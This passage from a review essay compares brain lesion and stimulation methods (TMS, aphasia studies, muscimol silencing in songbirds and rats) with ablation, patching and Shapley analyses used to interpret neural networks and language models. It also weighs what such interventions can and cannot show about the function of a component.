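The damaged models answered 20 prompts from an aphasia test designed for text. Another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 transcripts of human speech, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human transcripts (per cent) | Model outputs (per cent) |
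|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2 | 14.4 |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Empty speech | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9 | 43.4 |
| Going off topic | 31.6 | 39.4 |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

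Part of the difference may come from how the models generated text. They always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. When the researchers allowed some randomness, the results for repetition and for combinations of symptoms changed. This way of generating text is unlikely to explain why the models almost never had trouble finding words.

The location of the damage did matter. Feed-forward lesions made answers vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic, while attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. Lesions in roughly the last 30 per cent of layers had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once did. If larger models are generally this robust, a harmless lesion in one of them is weak evidence of what the damaged layer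 normally does.

### Closer matches with patients

Other researchers report a stronger resemblance. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, disrupted parts of a language model to reproduce the behaviour of people with aphasia. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) compares patients' speech with the output of a damaged mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few of its many parallel subnetworks, called experts.

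In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a model of this kind and a comparable ordinary one. They tried to reproduce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained the models on transcripts from patients with each type and targeted the components that contributed most to the training. Overwriting up to 2 per cent of components with random weights lowered scores on a standard aphasia test, and damaging the targeted components lowered them more than damaging randomly chosen ones.

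The overall test score measures how severe an impairment is, not which type it is. A separate classifier could tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like text, but the researchers applied it to the models they had trained on transcripts, not to the damaged ones. Their evidence that the damaged models showed distinct types comes largely from example answers to "How are you today?" The undamaged models also scored only 93.97 to 94.82, and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so very slight damage would be enough to put a model below the cutoff.

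Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to reproduce how individual patients with aphasia name pictures. They used LLaVA, a language model that can process images, and a test in which people name 175 pictures. To create each lesion, they multiplied some of the weights in one layer by 1 + ε, where ε is random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2. The damage is severe, since 18 to 31 per cent of the altered weights change sign.

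The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and noise level, each with 50 random seeds. For each of 278 patients, they looked for the lesion that best matched the patient on seven kinds of response, such as correct answers, related words and invented words. For 97.8 per cent of patients, at least one lesion matched six or more of the seven to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person.

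With 200,000 attempts per patient, some good matches are likely by chance. For a fairer comparison, the researchers drew just five lesions at a time, and at least one matched a patient on six or more kinds of response 34.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 25.8 per cent when they shuffled the results so that each kind of response kept its usual frequencies but no longer varied with the others. The real lesions had no advantage for matches on five or more kinds. The damaged model therefore reproduces some of the relationships between types of error, but far less than one might conclude from the figure of 97.8 per cent.

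It also rarely replaced a word with an unrelated one that sounds similar. Such errors made up at most 8.4 per cent of responses in any layer, compared with about 38 per cent in patients who make mainly this kind of error. The gap probably arises because language models process words and word pieces, not speech sounds.

### Stroke lesions as a standard for language models

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes using stroke patients to check claims about what the parts of a language model do. For example, if certain layers process meaning, damaging them should produce errors like those of people with damage to brain regions that process meaning.

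The researchers first used data from about 200 stroke patients to predict the damage to each of 24 brain regions from the types of error a patient made. The predictions explained at most 26 per cent of the variation between patients. The researchers then damaged LLaVA in thousands of ways and predicted a brain lesion for each damaged model, treating its errors as if a patient had made them. They compared each predicted lesion with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's.

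The predicted lesion resembled the lesions of the five matched patients more than those of five random patients in 67 per cent of cases for picture naming and 68 per cent for sentence completion, compared with about half expected by chance. The improvement in correlation was small, averaging 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

A more basic weakness is that the test uses only the proportion of each type of error from the language model. Because the prediction method learned from the same patients, an invented but plausible set of proportions might pass just as easily. A pass therefore shows that the model's errors resemble those of patients, but not that a damaged layer corresponds to a brain region. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the anatomical pattern in their results may come from the human data. As a better test, they suggest starting with patients and checking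 whether different deficits match damage to different layers. Two of the researchers have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.

That test would require stable results about the layers, which do not yet exist. Fridriksson's group found the early layers of LLaVA relatively robust, but Yang's group, which includes several of the same researchers, found that damaging the first layer of the same model was far more harmful than damaging the last. Average accuracy was 20 per cent with the first layer damaged and 72 per cent with the last. Fridriksson's group tested weaker noise, which may account for some of the difference.

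### The missing timed pulse

The patients in Yang's study had their strokes almost four years earlier on average, so their brains had time to reorganise. Nobody retrained the damaged models before testing them, so in this respect they are more like people receiving TMS. The errors that people make during brief stimulation of language areas would therefore be a fairer comparison than those of long-term patients.

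In another respect, the language model experiments are much closer to strokes, because the damage stays in place for the whole test:

| Study | What changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrer and colleagues | activity near a simulated electrode | one pass through the network, with no time course |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | activations of selected units | lasting |
| *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* | weights set to zero | lasting |
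| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | weights overwritten | lasting |
| Yang and colleagues; Fridriksson and colleagues | weights multiplied by noise | lasting |

None of the lasting interventions could produce a critical window. Even the noise added to the weights is the same for every word and picture, whereas the activity that a magnetic pulse adds varies from trial to trial.

*Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) comes closer to a timed pulse. It simulates stimulation in a recurrent network that imitates the brain areas controlling grasping. In one example, the stimulation lasts a single time step, and its effects spread to other units and later steps. But the purpose was to design devices that restore movement, not to find out when an area is needed.

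No published study appears to have simulated a TMS pulse at a series of delays in a network trained on a visual task. Miyawaki's model included a pulse at different delays, but it represents a small patch of cortex and does not perform visual recognition.

The recurrent networks in *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* would suit such an experiment because each layer takes one time step to process its input. Researchers could add noise to one layer at one step, repeat this for every layer and step, and plot the errors. The paper also includes one-way networks with a similar number of parameters, which could serve as controls. If the image appeared for only one step, a second window in which noise in an early layer caused errors would be a sign of recurrence, as in the two-area example. However, some of these networks' loops run within a layer instead of back from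 a later one.

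## What an effect, or its absence, allows one to infer

If performance changes when researchers disturb V5 or an attention head, they conclude that the part made a difference. Many of their disputes are about what else they can conclude.

### Four claims about a part

A change in performance is relevant to four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
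|---|---|---|
| The part matters | changing it changes the behaviour in at least some circumstances | one well-controlled effect |
| The part is necessary | the behaviour cannot occur without it | removing it abolishes the behaviour, and nothing else can take over |
| The part is sufficient | its normal activity produces the behaviour, given the state of everything else | restoring it brings back a missing behaviour |
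| The part performs a particular computation | for example, it works out the direction of motion | effects that follow from this hypothesis and not from its rivals |

Philosophers make the weakest claim precise by saying that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stayed fixed, as Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. Path patching in a network comes close to meeting this condition. But after a pulse over V5, the rest of the brain reacts within milliseconds, so the experimenter learns only that the pulse affected performance by some route.

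It is harder to show that an area is necessary. In Stevens's experiment, the larger effect was a fall in accuracy from about 75 to 60 per cent. With two possible answers, people who guess are right half the time. If participants either saw the direction or guessed, they saw it on about 50 per cent of trials without the pulse and 20 per cent with it. V5, or something the pulse reached through V5, evidently mattered. But people still saw the direction on some trials, either because they can see it without V5 or because the pulse did not fully disable V5.

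Whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour depends on what else is working. For example, a patch that changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris" succeeds only because the rest of the network can use the patched activation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, add that such a patch does not show necessity, since the same behaviour might come about in another way. A stricter test of sufficiency, described by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, is to ablate every connection outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

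Even a necessary part may not perform the computation of interest. Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, illustrate this with a dirt bike. If the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, but the engine generates the force and the chain only transmits it. Similarly, a damaged brain region may only have supplied signals to the region that performs the computation. V1 is an obvious candidate for this role in motion perception because it is the main source of signals to V5. Bassett and Bertolero recommend combining lesions with measurements of the whole system, for example to check whether the chain's speed varies with the wheel's.

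### Double dissociation

Suppose a patient with damage to the brain's language areas can no longer speak but can still do arithmetic. This single dissociation may only mean that the arithmetic test was easier, so that mild damage anywhere would have affected speech first. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can speak but not do arithmetic makes that explanation much less likely, because speech would have to be the harder task for one patient and the easier task for the other. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and He and colleagues describe it as stronger evidence that two regions have separate functions. In the experiment by Silvanto, Lavie and Walsh, different pulse delays took the place of different tasks.

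A double dissociation can arise without separate functions. Suppose parts A and B both contribute to two tasks. Each part has the value 1 when intact and 0 when removed. The signal for task 1 is 3A + B, the signal for task 2 is A + 3B, and each task succeeds if its signal is at least 3. Removing A then makes only task 1 fail, and removing B makes only task 2 fail.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
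| Both parts intact | 4, succeeds | 4, succeeds |
| A removed | 1, fails | 3, succeeds |
| B removed | 3, succeeds | 1, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, but both tasks use both parts. If success required a signal of 4, removing either part would make both tasks fail, and the dissociation would disappear. Measuring the signals would show that both tasks use A, because removing it lowers one signal by 3 and the other by 1. A double dissociation in pass-or-fail results is therefore good evidence that two parts contribute in different proportions, but not that either is dedicated to one task.

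Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, make the related objection that double dissociation studies still rely on damaging one part at a time, so they can misjudge parts whose effects depend on each other. They cite Jonas and Kording, who simulated a computer chip, disabled each transistor in turn and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for others, and Jonas and Kording called such results "grossly misleading". Two such transistors could easily form a double dissociation, yet no transistor is specific to a game, because each performs a simple operation that some programs happen to need.

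The timing argument about V1 and V5 is less vulnerable to this criticism. Both areas may be active throughout a trial, and a disturbance may cause errors only when the task depends heavily enough on the disturbed area. The order of the windows would still indicate when each area matters most, which is enough for the argument. It would not show that V1 is idle during the V5 window.

### What controls can rule out

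The controls in a TMS experiment have fairly close counterparts in network research:

| Alternative explanation | TMS control | Network control |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure has side effects | a sham pulse, which clicks but does not stimulate effectively | overwriting an activation with its own value, which should change nothing |
| Any disturbance of this size would do the same | another site, at the same strength and delays | random components from similar layers, disturbed by a similar amount |
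| The disturbance impairs performance in general | a task that should not need the area | prompts that should not need the component |
| The new activity is harmful, whatever information it carries | no good counterpart | a patch from an unrelated input |

A sham pulse controls for side effects of magnetic stimulation, such as clicks and blinks. Networks have no such side effects, so the equivalent control mainly checks for programming errors. A patch from an unrelated prompt is more informative. Suppose that replacing an attention head's activation with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower lowers the logit of "Rome". If an activation from a sentence about cooking lowers it just as much, the change does not depend on anything the head encodes about the Eiffel Tower.

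Network researchers can also test many more control sites. Suppose ablating ten chosen heads lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. A single random set of ten that lowers it by 4 points is a weak comparison, since another random set might lower it by 15. Researchers can instead compare the chosen heads with 99 random sets. If the chosen heads were no different from the others, they would have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing more harm than all 99 sets. This reasoning fails if the researchers picked the heads because ablating them did harm on the same prompts. A TMS experimenter would have to stimulate the same people more for each additional site, and could not find 99 comparable patches of cortex.

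*A Path Already Walked* argues that interpretability should borrow another kind of control from research on brain networks, the null model. A null model preserves some properties of a network and scrambles the rest, to show which results need no special explanation. The paper lists eight ways to apply ideas from that field to transformers and says how to tell if each has failed, but it reports no experiments on transformers.

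### Silencing an area that the song can do without

Even a well-controlled effect can be misleading. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used the drug muscimol to silence Nif, a small area of the zebra finch brain, in five birds. Nif excites another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the bird's learned song. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds, like those of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the result.

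When Otchy and colleagues permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the songs were close to normal as soon as the birds began singing again two days later. This counts against the obvious conclusion that Nif produces part of the song.

To find out what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif on that side, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. When the birds resumed singing, after about an hour on average, some of their songs were badly degraded. The songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity initially changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif. Silencing Nif therefore seems to disrupt song by temporarily disabling HVC.

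Experiments on rats gave a similar result. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted this skill, but rats without that part of the motor cortex could still perform it when tested 5 to 10 days after surgery. One rat that failed with the drug later succeeded after the lesion.

Otchy and colleagues also used light to activate neurons in the rats' motor cortex for as little as 50 ms, starting at the first lever press. This too disrupted the skill, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest. Of these experiments, this one is the most like TMS because it briefly added activity instead of removing it.

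Otchy and colleagues argue against the possibility that other parts of the brain took over from the missing area. Each animal's skill returned in its original, individual form without practice, which would be surprising if the brain had found a new way to perform it. They suggest instead that the neurons in HVC became more excitable to make up for the lost input. In their computer model of HVC, this increase in excitability was enough to restore the song.

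On this account, HVC normally relies on Nif's excitation but gets no information from it that the song requires. Otchy and colleagues call such an area "permissive", and an area that contributes essential information or computation "instructive". Suddenly disturbing either kind of area can have the same effect. Otchy and colleagues include TMS among the methods with this problem. Reardon (2015) reports in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent changes had different effects. He said that any manipulation may reveal only part of the picture, because the brain operates on several timescales.

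Even a narrow critical window does not establish that the stimulated area carries out the essential computation. Suppose V1 had only a permissive role at 100 ms, keeping another area active while that area carried out the computation. Pulses over V1 would do harm only during that computation, so the critical window would be narrow but would show when the other area was working.

Network researchers can partly test whether a component is permissive by comparing zero ablation with mean ablation. If only zero ablation impairs performance, later layers probably depend on the component's constant background output, much as HVC depends on Nif's excitation. The slow units in Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks seem to have supported the faster rhythms in this way. TMS does not allow this comparison, because the experimenter cannot hold V5 at its average activity.

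### Compensation can hide a contribution

A missing effect can be just as misleading. Removing the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent because "backup" heads, which contribute little in the intact model, compensated for much of the loss.

Researchers call this self-repair and can estimate its size. They calculate how much a head adds directly to the logit difference, then ablate the head and measure how much the logit difference falls. Suppose the head adds 2 but the fall is only 0.5. Later components must have made up the other 1.5, so self-repair is 75 per cent. Judged by the ablation alone, the head's direct contribution would have seemed a quarter of its true size.

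Hu and colleagues point out that self-repair varies between inputs. An average effect close to zero could therefore come from complete compensation on most prompts and none on the rest. Self-repair is also one of the reasons He and colleagues give for why finding a component that affects a behaviour does not guarantee that researchers can correct the behaviour by editing that component.

Brains can also compensate within a single trial. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember, over a short delay, which movement to make. During the delay, the activity of neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides,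 the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay.

Hu and colleagues explain why the two results together imply that the sides are partly redundant, with connections that allow either to restore the other. If each side maintained the plan entirely by itself, the silenced side would have had nothing to recover it from. Silencing one side would have destroyed the plan on both if each constantly needed the other.

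Silencing only one side could have made it seem unimportant. The same risk applies to a pulse over V5, and it makes critical windows harder to interpret. If the visual system can restore disturbed activity, an early pulse may be harmless because the activity recovers before the person answers, while a later pulse causes errors because there is too little time to recover. The window would then depend partly on when the person has to respond. Experimenters could test this by demanding faster answers. If previously harmless pulses began to cause errors, recovery had probably been hiding their effect.

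Redundancy can limit the lasting effects of a permanent lesion, as it does in the control of eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods in animals, explains that the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one of them have only passing difficulties, but those that lose both have lasting ones. The primer cites this as a case where temporary and permanent lesions have given different results, so a researcher who used only one method could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

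### How compensation arises

Compensation in a transformer works differently from most compensation in a brain:

| System | What changes | How long it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with fixed weights | later components receive different input and so produce different output | part of one forward pass | backup heads in GPT-2 small |
| Brain, ongoing activity | connected neurons pull disturbed activity back on course | part of one trial | premotor cortex in mice |
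| Brain, self-regulation | neurons adjust how easily they fire | hours to days | HVC after the loss of Nif |
| Brain, relearning | practice changes connections or strategies | days to months | rehabilitation after a stroke |

Backup heads in a transformer read from the residual stream, so when an earlier head's output is missing, their fixed weights produce a different result without detecting any damage. The ablated activation itself stays wrong for the rest of the pass. In the mice, by contrast, the silenced area recovered its own activity. A recurrent network with fixed weights could do the same, since its units compute new activations at the next step.

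Unless someone retrains it, an ablated network can compensate only immediately, through changes in the output of later components. Researchers can prevent this by holding all later components at their normal values while they ablate a head, which lets them measure what the head contributes by itself.

A behaviour can recover without the system returning to its original state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a songbird brain area. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals. But neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and one of the area's rhythms stayed abnormally strong. Some other change had evidently compensated for the muting.

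### Damaging several parts at once

If parts can stand in for each other, an obvious remedy is to damage them in combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested this on a small network that played the video game Space Invaders, which they produced with an algorithm that repeatedly varies networks and keeps the best. The network had 12 inputs and six output neurons, one for each possible action. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a person. With its weights shuffled, it scored only 129, so its score depended on what it had learned.

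The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection separately. Removing the connection from one output neuron, neuron 0, to itself did the most harm. Yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did no harm.

This happens because neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". One of the inputs drives it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 usually wins the competition between actions, and the player stands still. Also removing the input that drives neuron 0 restores normal play. Similarly, a second brain lesion can reverse a deficit caused by the first. This effect, first described in cats, can have several causes in a living brain, but relearning cannot explain it in this network because the weights never changed.

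To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine removing every part and then putting them back in a random order. A part's contribution is how much the score rises when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = average of [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

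where S is the set of parts already back in place and *v* is the score. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network, provided that a network with no parts scores zero.

If either of two components is enough for a behaviour worth 1, component *a* contributes 1 when it is restored first and 0 when it is restored second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, even though ablating *a* alone would have shown no effect. If the behaviour needs both components, *a* contributes 0 when restored first and 1 when restored second, which again gives 0.5. The Shapley value therefore detects redundant parts but cannot distinguish redundancy from mutual dependence. Fakhar and Hilgetag used a separate calculation for pairs, whose result is negative when two parts overlap and positive when they contribute more together than separately. In the game-playing network, the strongest positive result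 came from neuron 0's self-connection and the input that drives it.

Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, although removing it alone made almost no difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard single-lesion results as biased for this reason, but the two methods measure different things. Removing one neuron shows how its loss affects an otherwise intact network. The Shapley value also averages over networks with most parts missing, which may behave unlike anything a researcher wants to explain.

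The number of possible combinations is another obstacle. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small can be removed in about 2 × 10⁴³ different combinations. Researchers have to sample, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 random orders. In people, they cannot choose the combinations at all. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to patients by dividing the brain into 150 areas and relying on the combinations that their strokes happened to damage.

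*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out that a Shapley value is a single number for a whole performance, so it does not show when a part contributed. One solution would be to treat each area at each time step as a separate part, as in an unrolled graph. Two areas and ten time steps would make 20 parts and just over a million combinations, which is feasible to test in a small recurrent network but not with magnetic pulses.

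### From location to computation

None of these methods shows directly what a part computes. Geiger and colleagues explain why for ablation. In their theory, researchers explain a network by comparing it with a simpler causal model and checking that interventions on the two have matching results. To represent an ablation, the simpler model needs only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that is on when the component is ablated. The output is normal unless the switch is on, in which case it shows the predicted impairment. No variable represents what the component contains. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can help determine whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

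The same model fits a TMS experiment, with the stimulus as the input, the response as the output and the pulse as the switch. Varying the pulse delay, instead of switching the pulse on and off, adds information about when the area matters, but neither method shows what the area computes.

Patching can also test a more detailed hypothesis about what a component does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that one component holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but patch in the component's activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. Patching a component that only helped with addition in some general way would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Researchers can repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives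 the predicted answer.

Predicting the direction of an effect also helps distinguish the loss of specific information from general damage. Millière and Buckner describe a test of whether BERT, an early language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers altered the model's internal representation of a word so that it wrongly indicated that the word was either inside or outside such a clause. If the model uses this information, one change should increase errors and the opposite change should reduce them. General damage should increase errors in both cases. A magnetic pulse over V5 cannot be used for a test like this, because it excites neurons regardless of which direction of motion they prefer.

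Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticize many interpretability studies for finding a component with a causal effect and presenting its location as the mechanism, without describing what it does or how the steps fit together. They suggest that this may be why knowing where a language model seems to store a fact did not help researchers choose which layer to edit. They compare this with research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which brain areas were involved but came to understand them better only after proposing specific steps for those areas to carry out.

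He and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability should borrow from neuroscience. They think interpretability research has concentrated on which components do what and paid too little attention to what problem the system is solving. They recommend several methods that interpretability researchers seldom use, such as predicting a layer's activity from known features and measuring how much of it those features leave unexplained. An ablation could not reveal this unexplained activity, because it tests only the components and behaviours that someone has thought of.

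Hu and colleagues turn similar concerns into five principles, preceded by a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it. Applied to V5 and to an attention head, they raise the following questions:

| Principle | V5 | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Results depend on measurement | Would another pulse strength or task give the same window? | Would another replacement value or score give the same effect? |
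| The unit of study is a hypothesis | Is the relevant unit V5, one part of it or a wider network? | Is it the head, a direction or a group of heads? |
| Information may be present but unused | Does perception depend on the direction signals in V5? | Does the output depend on what a probe can read? |
| Mattering is different from having a particular role | Does V5 work out direction, or only keep other areas active? | Does the head supply the answer, or only background activity? |
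| Roles have to fit together | Does V5 need to send signals back to V1? | Which heads does it depend on? |
| Explanations should hold in other conditions | Do the windows recur with other speeds and people? | Does the circuit recur in other models? |

These principles do not specify how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues do not test whether following them leads to better explanations. Their most practical advice is to state what a component is supposed to do, then predict where and when disturbing it should have an effect and what should stay the same. The prediction that V1 would have two separate critical windows is an example. For an attention head, the equivalent would be to predict at which token positions ablating it should change the answer and at which it should not.
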